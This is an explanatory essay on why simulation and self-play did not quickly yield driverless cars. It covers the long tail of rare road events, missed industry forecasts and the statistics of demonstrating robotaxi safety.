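# Simulation and rare road events in the development of driverless cars

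## Background: driving systems, simulated miles and the long tail

A driverless car is a road vehicle that a computer drives with no human at the wheel. Its driving system consists of the sensors, software and computer that together do all the driving. A robotaxi is a driverless car for hire. Robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled during 2025, to 8,000 vehicles in over two dozen major cities, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global safety rules for driving systems. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) notes that the rules came a decade after early predictions of widespread automated driving had failed to come true.

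Developers did much of their testing and training in simulation. A simulated mile is one the driving software covers in a computer model of the road. Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent, Alphabet, reports tens of billions of simulated miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. By 2017, programs for Go and chess had surpassed the best human players by practising against themselves in simulation. The puzzle is why so much simulated driving did not produce a comparable result as quickly.

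### What a driving system does

Engineers define driving as a set of real-time tasks. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, lists steering, accelerating and braking, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. It excludes choosing the destination and the time of travel.

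Engineers commonly divide driving software into four functions. Perception turns the sensors' output into a description of the scene, such as a cyclist twenty metres ahead with a parked van in front of her. Prediction estimates what each road user will do over the next few seconds, in this case that the cyclist will probably swing out around the van. Planning compares the possible paths and speeds and selects one, here slowing down rather than overtaking. Control converts that plan into commands to the brakes and the steering. The cycle repeats many times a second, and an early error affects the later steps. If perception misses the van, the software has no basis for predicting that the cyclist will move out.

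Waymo's cars carry cameras, which read signs and the colours of traffic lights; lidar, which measures the shape of the surroundings with laser light; and radar, which tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog or dust. The cars also use a detailed stored map. The four functions need not be separate programs. The industry began with many small programs, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for traffic lights, and Waymo has since merged them into fewer, larger neural networks. It does not use a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands, because engineers cannot easily see how such a network reaches a decision. A separate layer of software checks every path the main system proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it.

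### Supervised and driverless systems

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation everywhere a typical driver could drive). Most of the public confusion concerns Levels 2 and 4. A Level 2 system steers and controls the speed, but a person must constantly watch the road, deal with anything the system fails to recognise, and take over immediately when necessary. A Level 4 system does all of the driving. If a component such as a sensor fails or conditions become unsuitable, the system must bring the car to a stable stop without relying on anyone to step in.

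When a Level 2 system errs and the driver corrects it, no crash occurs, so even a large total of supervised miles reveals little about what would have happened without a driver. Under SAE International's definitions, a system's level depends on what its maker designed it to do, so a prototype designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 while a test driver supervises it. The level specifies who is responsible for the driving but does not measure how well the system drives.

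Level 4 also allows human help. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere sends a driverless car information or advice. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote worker looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. The driving system still does the steering and braking, so the standard distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving.

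Level 4 systems work only within an operating domain, the places, roads, speeds and weather in which they may drive (also called the operational design domain, or ODD). The new UN rules require makers to specify this domain. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, lists geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic. Some domains are much easier than others. SAE International points out that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades, since barriers keep everything else off the track. A claim that a company "has achieved Level 4" means little without knowing where, at what speed and in what weather its system can drive.

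### The long tail

Even a well-chosen domain has a long tail, meaning the many kinds of road situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. If there were 10,000 such kinds and a car met each of them once in a million miles, it would meet one every hundred miles on average. Its developers might still have few or no recordings of any particular kind.

Road works are an everyday example. Most drivers pass cones and barriers often, yet each site has its own layout. A lane may end early, a detour may cross a double yellow line, or an old marking may contradict a new sign. In *Dash2Sim* (2026), Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues call work zones a persistent failure mode for commercial driving systems and test how planning software handles them. They rebuilt dashcam videos from 17 American cities as three-dimensional scenes and ran five planners through 2,201 of them. The best planner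 scored below 60 out of 100, and perception errors could not explain the low score because the software received the exact position of every object. The human driver's recorded path scored above 90 in every scene, partly because the researchers used that score to decide which scenes were sound enough to keep.

The planners had trained on ordinary city driving, where following the middle of the marked lane is nearly always right, but a row of cones makes it wrong. Every score rose when Ghosh and colleagues stopped penalising planners for straying from the human driver's route through the cones. None of the planners in this comparison had trained on the road-works scenes, so the result is evidence that they transfer poorly from common situations to rare ones. It does not show that a planner could not learn to handle road works from enough examples.

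Research groups differ on how rare a situation must be to count as long-tail. For *WOD-E2E*, Waymo's researchers Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected about 12 hours of driving in situations with a frequency below 0.03%, which as a share of driving time is less than a minute in 55 hours. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) ranks situations by frequency and counts everything outside the most common 80% as long-tail. Because 88% of the scenarios took place by day, night driving counts as long-tail, even though its frequency is about 400 times Waymo's limit. A system can therefore do well on a "long-tail" test that uses one definition without being tested on the situations covered by the other.

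Simulation lets developers test a driving system in such situations without waiting for them to occur on the road. The simplest type is log replay, in which traffic moves as it was recorded, whatever the driving system does. In closed-loop simulation, the driving system's actions change what happens next, so a following car brakes when the system brakes. Those reactions come from simulated road users, which are software models of other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. Synthetic simulators use towns and traffic that designers built by hand, as in a video game. Reconstructed scenes, like those of Ghosh and colleagues, start from recordings of real streets. A world model is a neural network that generates what happens next in a scene. All of these methods leave some sim-to-real gap, a difference between how a system performs in simulation and on the road.

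### Why Go and chess yielded to self-play

The standard examples of superhuman skill learned in simulation are the game programs of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory. Its Go program AlphaGo first learned from databases of human games, as *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without them through self-play, in which a system trains by interacting with copies of itself. A more general version, AlphaZero, then mastered chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with one method.

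Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the procedure. A neural network takes a board position and produces two things: a probability for each possible move, **p**, and an estimate of the final result, v. Before each move the program plays out several hundred continuations in its own simulator, guided by the network, and this search yields an improved set of move probabilities, **π**. The program picks moves in this way for both sides until the game ends, and the rules give the result z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the quantity

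l = (z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term shrinks as the network predicts results more accurately, and the second shrinks as its initial move prediction gets closer to what the search found. The last term keeps the parameters small. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better examples to learn from.

AlphaZero started from random play and overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. It later lost none of 100 games against Stockfish. Four features of board games made this possible, and driving only partly shares them.

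AlphaZero received the complete rules of each game, which determine the legal moves and the position that follows each one. Roads have fixed physics and a written traffic code, but neither lists every situation a driver may encounter. Circumstances can also override the code. For example, a police officer at a crash site can wave cars through a red light, and the driver has to understand the gesture.

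The games could also be simulated exactly and at little cost. A simulated game of chess is a real game of chess, and Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips to generate 44 million of them in nine hours, or about 1,360 a second. Simulating driving also costs little compared with running cars, but exactness is the advantage it most clearly lacks, because a driving simulator only approximates tyres, sensors, light and people. Ghosh and colleagues judge the gap between simulation and reality to be wider for synthetic scenes than for scenes that start from real footage. A learner can pick up habits that work only because the simulator is wrong, and it gets no practice in events that the simulator cannot produce.

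Games also have the advantage of a clear score, because a win, a draw or a loss needs no judgement. A crash is just as clear, but it is rare, and a car can avoid crashing by not moving. Developers must therefore weigh safety against progress, legality and comfort. Waymo uses a separate AI "critic" to assess all of these, and Xu and colleagues score a planned path by raters' judgements, because more than one response to the same scene may be acceptable. The road-works tests show how these goals can conflict: one planner barely advanced, another made progress but crashed often, and a third made progress but gave a less comfortable ride.

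A driving system must also meet a reliability bar, which means keeping its failure rate low enough to do its job or be allowed to do it. AlphaZero was stronger than the champion shogi program despite losing eight of their 100 games, but a robotaxi that failed on eight of every 100 trips would be useless, however well it drove on the rest.

Finally, copies of the learner could stand in for its opponents. This works well in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, because a copy has the same goal as any other opponent and improves at the same pace as the learner, and a strategy that holds up against perfect play also holds up against weaker play. Traffic is different because drivers mostly want to avoid one another, and they do it through shared habits. Copies of one driving system could develop habits of their own, such as merging into gaps that no human would leave open,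 and these would fail with a human in the other car. Copies are also unlikely to behave like drivers who are drunk, lost or looking at a phone unless somebody designs them to. Only experiments can settle how much this matters in practice.

The four conditions explain why self-play succeeded so quickly in Go and chess, but simulation may still work without them. AlphaGo began with human games, and developers of driving systems likewise combine simulation with recordings and road miles. A narrow operating domain also makes driving somewhat more like a board game, because the simulator has to reproduce a smaller range of roads, speeds and weather accurately.

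### Three ways in which simulation could fall short

"Simulation did not solve driving" can mean three things. The first is that no amount of simulated practice produces a driver better than a human. The second is that such a driver arrives, but years later than developers expected. The third is that it arrives but is better than a human only under certain conditions, such as in particular cities, below certain speeds, in fair weather and with remote assistance on call. Crash rates in service can refute the first claim, provided that the comparison with human drivers is fair. The second can be checked by comparing dated forecasts with launch dates. Judging the third requires evidence of where the cars may drive, what still stops them and how often people help them.

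It is also hard to tell how much simulation has contributed to robotaxis' successes or failures, because no company has relied on it alone. A good safety record for Waymo's cars, for example, would not by itself show how much of their skill came from simulation. Waymo says that closed-loop simulation uncovers rare events before its cars meet them, but also that "there is no substitute for actual fully autonomous miles", because driving without a human exposes situations that simulation may oversimplify. These claims are compatible, though Waymo has a commercial interest in the second because it is one of the few companies with many such miles.

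## What was forecast and when driverless service arrived

### From races to forecasts

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held three races for driverless cars in the 2000s. No car finished the desert course in 2004, and five finished a second one in 2005. In 2007, six completed the Urban Challenge, which put them among other traffic on mock city streets. Chris Urmson was technology director of the winning team, according to the speaker's note to his talk *How a driverless car sees the road* (2015). Government and private investment stayed extremely limited in the years immediately after the Urban Challenge, according to a document on the website of the US Senate Commerce Committee. Google started its own project in 2009, which Urmson later led.

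Google's co-founder Sergey Brin made one of the best-known early forecasts on 25 September 2012, when California's governor signed a law on driverless cars at the company's headquarters. Brin said you could "count on one hand the number of years" before people would be able to experience the technology (Mountain View Voice, 2012). He expected a broad group of employees to test the cars within a year and the general public to have them "several years after that". Chea's Associated Press story on the same event, *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* (2012), reported a looser prediction, that the cars would be commercially available within a decade. The first report implies a deadline of 2017 and the second 2022, so any assessment of Brin's accuracy depends on which one is used.

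Brin said the cars had gone about 50,000 miles without a safety-critical intervention by the person at the wheel, but that this was not good enough. He also said the software still needed a human to take over in construction zones.

Urmson's best-known statement was more a goal than a forecast. In his March 2015 talk, he called the launch date "hard to say because it's a really complicated problem". He then said that his elder son, aged 11, could get a driving licence in four and a half years, or about September 2019, and that his team was committed to making sure that did not happen. Google's *Q&A with Chris Urmson, Head of the Self-Driving Car Project* (2015), published that July, presented the licence as his personal motivation. When asked how Google would bring the technology to market, he said the company was still working it out. By October, the press was reporting the goal as a timeline.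 Fortune (2015) wrote that he had "indicated a four-year time horizon" for a car that people could buy, and cited the remark about his son as support.

Urmson soon gave a much wider range. In a speech in March 2016, he said that newspapers put the wait at either three years or thirty, and that the truth was "a bit of both". IEEE Spectrum reported that he expected the cars to appear first in places with good weather and easy roads, which is roughly what happened.

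By 2019 Urmson was running a driverless-vehicle company, Aurora, and expected the cars to join the roads gradually "over the next 30 to 50 years". In his post *AGI Has Been Delayed*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks quoted this from an article in The Ringer and treated it as a sign that the industry was retreating from its early dates. A reader's comment on the post cited other interviews, in which Urmson expected small deployments and then tens of thousands of vehicles within about five years. That forecast proved too early, since robotaxi fleets in China and the United States together had only 8,000 cars at the end of 2025.

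Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, made less guarded forecasts. The same article in The Ringer lists four from between 2015 and 2019, each with a deadline one or two years away. In April 2019 he predicted that a million Teslas would be on the road the following year with hardware reliable enough that "no one needs to pay attention". Brooks responded by predicting that on 31 December 2020 there would be no Tesla taxis taking paying members of the public where they chose to go, on ordinary streets and without a safety driver. Brooks was right. Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat.

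Established companies also set dates. Ford announced in August 2016 that it would have a high-volume Level 4 vehicle in a ride service in 2021. A month later John Zimmer, co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote that driverless cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. General Motors told investors in November 2017 that it would launch robotaxis at scale in dense cities in 2019.

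| Who and when | What they promised | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, September 2012 | People will be able to experience driverless cars ("count on one hand" the years) | 2017 | Public rides in part of Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Brin, same event, as Chea reported it | Commercially available within a decade | 2022 | True of a hired ride in Phoenix, false of a car to buy |
| Urmson, March 2015 (a goal) | His son will not get a driving licence at 16 | September 2019 | Missed as a general goal; Waymo began letting teenagers ride alone in Phoenix in summer 2025 |
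| Musk, 2015 | "Complete autonomy" for Teslas | 2017 | Missed |
| Musk, 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 | Missed; still not done in May 2019 |
| Ford, August 2016 | High-volume Level 4 ride service | 2021 | Missed; Ford shut down its driverless-car venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| Lyft, September 2016 | Driverless cars provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | Missed |
| Musk, 2017 | Passengers can safely sleep in a Tesla | About 2019 | Missed |
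| General Motors, November 2017 | Robotaxis at scale in dense cities | 2019 | Missed; limited public rides in San Francisco in 2022; funding ended in 2024 |
| Musk, April 2019 | A million Teslas that need no attention from a driver | 2020 | Missed |

### When the service arrived

By Brooks's three conditions, robotaxi service began in October 2020, when Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in part of metropolitan Phoenix. In 2019 its trial there had admitted only 400 approved riders. San Francisco followed in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Counting San Francisco from 2022 is lenient, because riders there still had to join a waiting list in mid-2023.

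Waymo then expanded faster. On 24 February 2026 it added Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, bringing it to ten metropolitan areas (CBS News, *Waymo's driverless taxis are now available in Dallas*). In early September it added Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Las Vegas became the fifteenth on 14 September, and Waymo was still in 15 cities in early December.

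A city enters this count well before most of its residents can use the service. In Dallas, Waymo began with "select riders" it invited through its app. The Las Vegas service opened with a few dozen cars, according to CNA's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*. The number of rides gives a better idea of scale. Waymo's paid rides grew tenfold, from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026).

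Those are company figures, but operators also report their rides to California's regulator. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that this data shows 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. If the national weekly total was a little over half a million, roughly 70% of the rides took place in California, and the other markets were still small.

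Driverless rides have increased, but the range of roads the cars may use has not grown steadily. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, but a year later it had paused them in every market after its cars drove into construction zones (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). It was still providing more than half a million trips a week on surface streets.

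### Simulated miles announced along the way

Well before any of these dates, Google was simulating three million miles of driving a day, according to Urmson's March 2015 talk. Four months later Google reported driving 10,000 miles a week on the road, about what a typical American drives in a year. At those rates, it simulated about 2,100 miles for each mile it drove on the road, and one day of simulation covered as many miles as a typical American drives in about 300 years.

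Google's driverless car project became Waymo at the end of 2016. The company reported 2.5 billion simulated miles for that year, and in July 2019 it announced a total of 10 billion. Fifteen months later, it opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix. Its total of simulated miles has since reached the tens of billions.

Anyone who read these figures as years of driving experience would have expected a superhuman driver by the end of 2015. A total of simulated miles is a poor guide to progress because it is not broken down by situation. A million miles could consist of quiet suburban driving or repeated passes through the same awkward junction. The announced totals do rule out the possibility that driverless service was delayed because developers ran too little simulation to notice a benefit.

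### How late is "late"?

Whether driverless cars are over a decade late, as critics often say, depends on the forecast and on what counts as arrival. The table compares the date of each milestone with September 2017, the deadline under the stricter version of Brin's forecast, and with September 2019, Urmson's goal.

| Milestone | Date | Years after Brin's date | Years after Urmson's date |
|---|---|---|---|
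| Public driverless rides in part of Phoenix | October 2020 | 3 | 1 |
| Driverless rides in San Francisco | 2022 | About 5 | About 3 |
| Ten metropolitan areas | February 2026 | 8½ | 6½ |
| 14 cities | September 2026 | 9 | 7 |
| A car that can drive anywhere | Not by December 2026 | Over 9 so far | Over 7 so far |

None of these delays has yet reached ten years. The charge of a ten-year delay holds only when counting from the date of the forecast. Driverless service reached ten metropolitan areas more than 13 years after Brin spoke, but that interval measures how long the work took rather than how late it was.

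The forecasts promised different milestones. Brin said people would be able to "experience" the technology, and if the Phoenix service counts, he was three years late. Musk's "complete autonomy" requires something close to a car that can drive anywhere, so his 2015 forecast is about nine years overdue. Urmson's goal falls between the two, because one limited service does not free a 16-year-old from needing a licence. Waymo first offered accounts for unaccompanied teenagers in Phoenix in the summer of 2025, nearly six years after his date. Infobae lists eight areas with such accounts in December 2026, none of them in California, where Urmson's team worked.

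### Christiano's bet, and whether everyone was too optimistic

In early 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet at even odds that the public would be able to use driverless ride services in ten US cities by July 2023. So many people disagreed that he made about a dozen similar bets, and he lost them. By his reckoning, Phoenix was the first city that might have met the standard, in 2022, and no other city clearly met it before the deadline. Waymo reached ten cities about two years and seven months after that.

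In April 2016 Christiano gave the ten-city outcome a probability of 60%. He put it at 50–60% in mid-2017 and below 50% by 2018. In 2023 he thought 30–40% would have been reasonable on the evidence he had in 2016, which came from 10 to 20 hours of reading about the field. At even odds, a one-dollar bet on an event of probability *p* has an expected gain of 2*p* − 1 dollars. That is a gain of 20 cents at 60% and a loss of 30 cents at 35%, the midpoint of his 2023 range.

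Christiano's dozen lost bets are weaker evidence against him than they may seem, because they all depended on much the same event. He gave the ten cities a 60% chance, which left a 40% chance of failure, whereas a sceptic who gave them a 10% chance left 90%. Failure was therefore 2.25 times as likely on the sceptic's forecast as on his. Christiano considered 10% about as unreasonable as 60%, since by 2023 the technology and regulation were mature enough to allow deployment, and the exact date depended on events such as the pandemic's damage to ride-hailing.

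In 2023 he made a new estimate, with a median of about two and a half years, or around the start of 2026, for reaching ten of the 50 largest US cities. Waymo's February 2026 announcement came close to this estimate, allowing for a looser list of cities and for riders who still needed an invitation.

His account of the people who bet against him counts against the claim that everyone was too optimistic. Almost everybody he spoke to in 2016 thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on driverless cars thought it was crazy. He attributed the impression of wild optimism to company valuations, vague headlines and Musk. Fortune's 2015 article likewise reported that most car executives had predicted that a commercial driverless car was a decade or more away. Judging by the next ten years, their prediction was more accurate than Google's.

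Fortune gave no count and Christiano was describing his own contacts, so neither source is a survey of experts. The bets also attracted people who disagreed with Christiano. Still, the two sources are enough to refute a claim about "everyone". They also make the promises of 2016 and 2017 look odd, because Ford and General Motors named dates two to five years away soon after most car executives had reportedly expected to wait ten.

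The companies had reasons to name early dates, whatever their engineers believed. Brin spoke at the signing of a law that Google had lobbied for, and General Motors was addressing investors. The same incentives apply today. In February 2026, the month Waymo raised $16 billion, its co-chief executive said the company was on track for more than one million rides a week by the end of the year. In mid-November it was reporting about half a million rides a week.

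A list of missed dates is therefore good evidence of what companies told the public, but poor evidence of what specialists expected. Musk's repeated misses are a reason to discount his next date, but they reveal little about what engineers who never gave a date expected. A missed date also doesn't identify the obstacle. Waymo planned to start commercial service in London in September 2026, but Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city* that the company still had no permit in the middle of that month.

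## The statistics of proving safety against rare events

A company may miss its launch date because its car drives too badly, or because it cannot show that the car drives well enough. Showing this is hard largely because road deaths are so rare per mile. A test fleet can drive for years without causing one, and it can still be unclear whether the fleet is safer than human drivers.

### How many miles a safety claim needs

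*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. Its benchmark was the American road death rate in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile.

The easiest case is a fleet that has no fatal crash at all. If each mile carries the same independent chance F of a death, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. A fleet that is only as safe as the benchmark could have a clean record by luck. The tester therefore wants n to be large enough that such luck has a probability of only 1 − C, where C is the chosen level of confidence. Setting (1 − F)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives

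n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F) ≈ −ln(1 − C) / F

The approximation works because ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F when F is tiny. For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3.00, so

n ≈ 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death when Kalra and Paddock wrote. By the same formula, that record ruled out only death rates more than about 210 times that of human drivers, at 95% confidence.

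Measuring the rate takes much longer than putting a ceiling on it. If a fleet has x deaths, the 95% margin of error on that count is roughly 1.96√x, which as a share of x is 1.96/√x. For a margin of 20%, the tester needs

x = (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, and n = 96 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 8.8 billion miles

The hundred cars would take 400 years. Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers is harder again when the difference is modest. With F₀ as the human rate and F₁ as the fleet's, the requirement is

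n = F₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (F₀ − F₁))²

The first number in the brackets sets the confidence at 95%, and the second gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Larger safety improvements take far fewer miles to demonstrate. A fleet with 5% fewer deaths would need to drive 215 billion miles, and one with 20% fewer would need 11 billion. By the same formula, a fleet that halved the death rate would need about 1.1 billion.

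| What the fleet must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

This reasoning requires no data about driverless cars. Researchers can use theory alone to work out what a given driving record could prove, but not whether the cars are safe. In 2016 they could already tell that no test fleet of the time would settle the question of death rates before launch.

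A large fleet can drive enough miles to measure its rates of injuries and crashes, but these may be a poor guide to its rate of deaths. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) makes a similar objection to counting the times a test driver takes over. These near-accidents are frequent enough to count, but their relation to accidents probably does not hold in difficult, rare cases. A company can also improve its figures by choosing easy roads.

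Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues at Mobileye, a driving-technology company, estimate that showing a car is as safe as a human driver would take 30 million miles, which is lower than RAND's figure for two reasons. They assume one death per million hours at 30 miles an hour, about three times RAND's rate per mile. They also use the distance in which one death would be expected, whereas 95% confidence requires three times that distance. They argue that society will demand a car a thousand times safer than a human driver, which raises the requirement to 30 billion miles. That target is their judgement of what the public will tolerate, and a less strict one would reduce the mileage in proportion.

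The calculation also assumes that the car, the roads and the human benchmark stay the same. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that changing one line of the planning software restarts the count of test miles, because the change may have introduced a new fault. The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, calls the RAND calculation dated and warns that each software update may invalidate earlier experience. Restarting from zero is the strictest reading, since engineers can sometimes show that a change leaves most of the car's behaviour unaffected. The human benchmark also changes, and Kalra and Paddock note that the American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. They add that the overall rate includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile.

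Engineers had faced this problem long before driverless cars. In a reply to Koopman in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin (2025) complained that the RAND paper cites neither of its two predecessors in aerospace, both published almost 25 years earlier.

### The curse of rarity

The shortage of rare events also affects learning. Liu and Feng argue in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022 preprint; revised version in Nature Communications, 2024) that this shortage is the root cause of the long-tail problem. Almost all driving data contains next to no information about the events that matter most for safety.

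Their argument concerns how a neural network trains. Each training example pulls the network's parameters in some direction, and the network moves by the average of the pulls. Suppose that one example in a million involves danger and that the pulls from the rest cancel out on average. The average still points the right way, but in any finite sample the noise from ordinary driving swamps it. If ρ is the share of dangerous examples, Liu and Feng prove that

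variance using all examples ≥ (1/ρ) × variance using only the dangerous ones

With ρ = 10⁻⁶, a learner that averages over all examples needs at least a million times as many as one that can tell which to ignore. The proof assumes that dangerous and ordinary examples affect training equally strongly on average, which Liu and Feng consider most plausible early in training. Ordinary examples should have less effect once a network has mastered ordinary driving, so the difference in the number of examples needed probably shrinks later on.

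The number of possible scenes adds to the difficulty. A scene combines weather, light, road layout and the movements of everyone present, and if each of d variables can take ten values, there are 10^d combinations. Self-play worked in Go despite the game's roughly 10³⁶⁰ positions (Liu and Feng's figure) because every game ends in a result that the program can learn from. Driving rarely provides such a result, since nearly every mile is uneventful.

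The rarity of dangerous events and the large number of variables in a driving scene are hard to handle together. Deep learning can handle huge numbers of combinations but struggles when so few examples are informative. Statistical methods for rare events can become exponentially less precise as variables are added, so most of them handle only short scenes with a few vehicles.

Liu and Feng suggest training only on dangerous events, but these are difficult to pick out. Crashes alone are not enough, because the network also needs examples of near misses that the car handled correctly. Much of the recording before a crash may be ordinary driving that belongs in neither group. They also suggest reasoning from ordinary events to rare ones, as people do when they learn to drive in under 100 hours, and using roadside sensors to make dangerous situations less frequent. Their theorem applies to an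 unaided learner that samples driving events as they naturally occur, so it does not limit a developer who finds a good way to select or generate rare cases.

### Fixing surprises one at a time

Developers find a failure, fix it and resume testing. Koopman (2018), in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, argued that this cycle may never make the cars acceptably safe if surprises have a heavy tail, meaning that a large share of the total risk comes from kinds of event that are each extremely rare.

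One imaginary road has 100 kinds of surprise, and a car meets each kind once in a million miles on average. Another has a million kinds, and a car meets each once in ten billion miles. On either road a car meets a surprise about every 10,000 miles, so engineers could not tell the roads apart from a short test.

Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles on each road, and its developers fix every kind of surprise it meets. On the first road, the fleet meets each kind about 100 times, so the developers fix them all. On the second, it meets about 9,950 different kinds, and fixing them removes only 1% of the surprises. The average distance between surprises rises from 10,000 miles to about 10,100.

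Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) point out in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, and in companion posts, that fixing one fault may introduce another. They also object when engineers discount old failures because they believe they have fixed the cause. Such a claim requires evidence that the diagnosis was right, which is hard to supply when the fix is to retrain a neural network.

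In a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman accepts that developers need to catch only enough surprises to make the remaining risk tolerable. He thinks that is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. The date is his opinion, since the heavy-tail argument does not imply a timetable. He defines an edge case as anything missing or scarce in a system's training data, however common it is on the road, and infers that any mistake not caused by faulty equipment must involve one. Under that definition, a list of failures cannot show whether edge cases are the main problem, because every failure except an equipment fault is automatically attributed to one.

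The imaginary second road is a pessimistic case, because each repair there helps with only one kind of surprise. In practice, training on one oddly placed row of cones may help a car with thousands of others. Koopman agrees that generalising from observed events to whole classes will help, and adds that cars will need a way to detect surprises to stay safe when they meet them. How much a heavy tail slows progress therefore depends on how widely repairs generalise and how reliably a car detects novelty, neither of which can be worked out from the shape of the tail.

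### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

A developer can partly tell which imaginary road the real one resembles by estimating the probability of unseen events, using the number of kinds of event that have appeared exactly once. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed this method while trying to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022).

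Suppose that a kind of surprise occurs at a rate of r per mile. Over n miles, the chance of never meeting it is e^(−rn), and the chance of meeting it exactly once is rn × e^(−rn). Its expected contribution to the surprises still unseen is its rate times the chance that it has not appeared, r × e^(−rn). That is the chance of meeting it once, divided by n. Adding up over all kinds, with N₁ for the number seen exactly once, gives

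rate of surprises of a kind not yet seen ≈ N₁ / n

If a fleet has met 1,000 kinds of surprise exactly once each in 100 million miles, it should meet a new kind about every 100,000 miles. The formula does not use the total number of kinds, so nobody has to guess it. On the first imaginary road, almost no kind would have been seen exactly once after 100 million miles, so the estimated rate of new kinds would be close to zero. On the second, about 9,900 kinds would have been seen exactly once, which correctly predicts a new kind about every 10,100 miles.

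The method has a firm mathematical basis when the samples are independent. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) reports that its bias falls in proportion to 1/n. But traffic violates the independence assumption. Koopman, Kane and Black list events that affect many cars at once, such as blizzards, wildfires and Halloween costumes. A fleet that has never driven through a blizzard can have a reassuringly low N₁ until the first one arrives. For the same reason, an estimate from Phoenix does not cover snow in Denver.

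The estimate also depends on how finely engineers divide events into kinds. N₁ rises if they count every layout of cones as a separate kind and falls if they count all road works as one. The rate of new kinds also doesn't measure how many of them are dangerous. Because a single sighting may be too little to learn from, *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to situations with fewer examples than a chosen minimum.

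The classic guarantees assume a sample size fixed in advance, so they don't hold if developers check the risk figure after every week of testing and launch as soon as it looks low enough. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers guarantees that remain valid when testers look at the results repeatedly and decide as they go.

### The effect of fleet size

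A person who drives 13,000 miles a year would encounter a once-per-million-miles event about once in 77 years, so most drivers would never encounter it. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would encounter it four times a week. If a new kind of surprise came up every 100,000 miles, the same fleet would encounter 40 new kinds every week.

*Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash* (Squair, 2018) reports Koopman's warning that very rare events will become visible once companies multiply their fleets. Doubling the miles doubles the incidents even when the risk per mile stays the same, so more incidents do not by themselves mean that the cars have become more dangerous. Human drivers collectively meet rare events far more often. In the United States they drive nearly three trillion miles a year, so they meet an event that occurs once per million miles about three million times. But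 different people react to it differently, and most of their mistakes attract no national attention, whereas cars that share software are likely to repeat the same mistake until someone corrects it.

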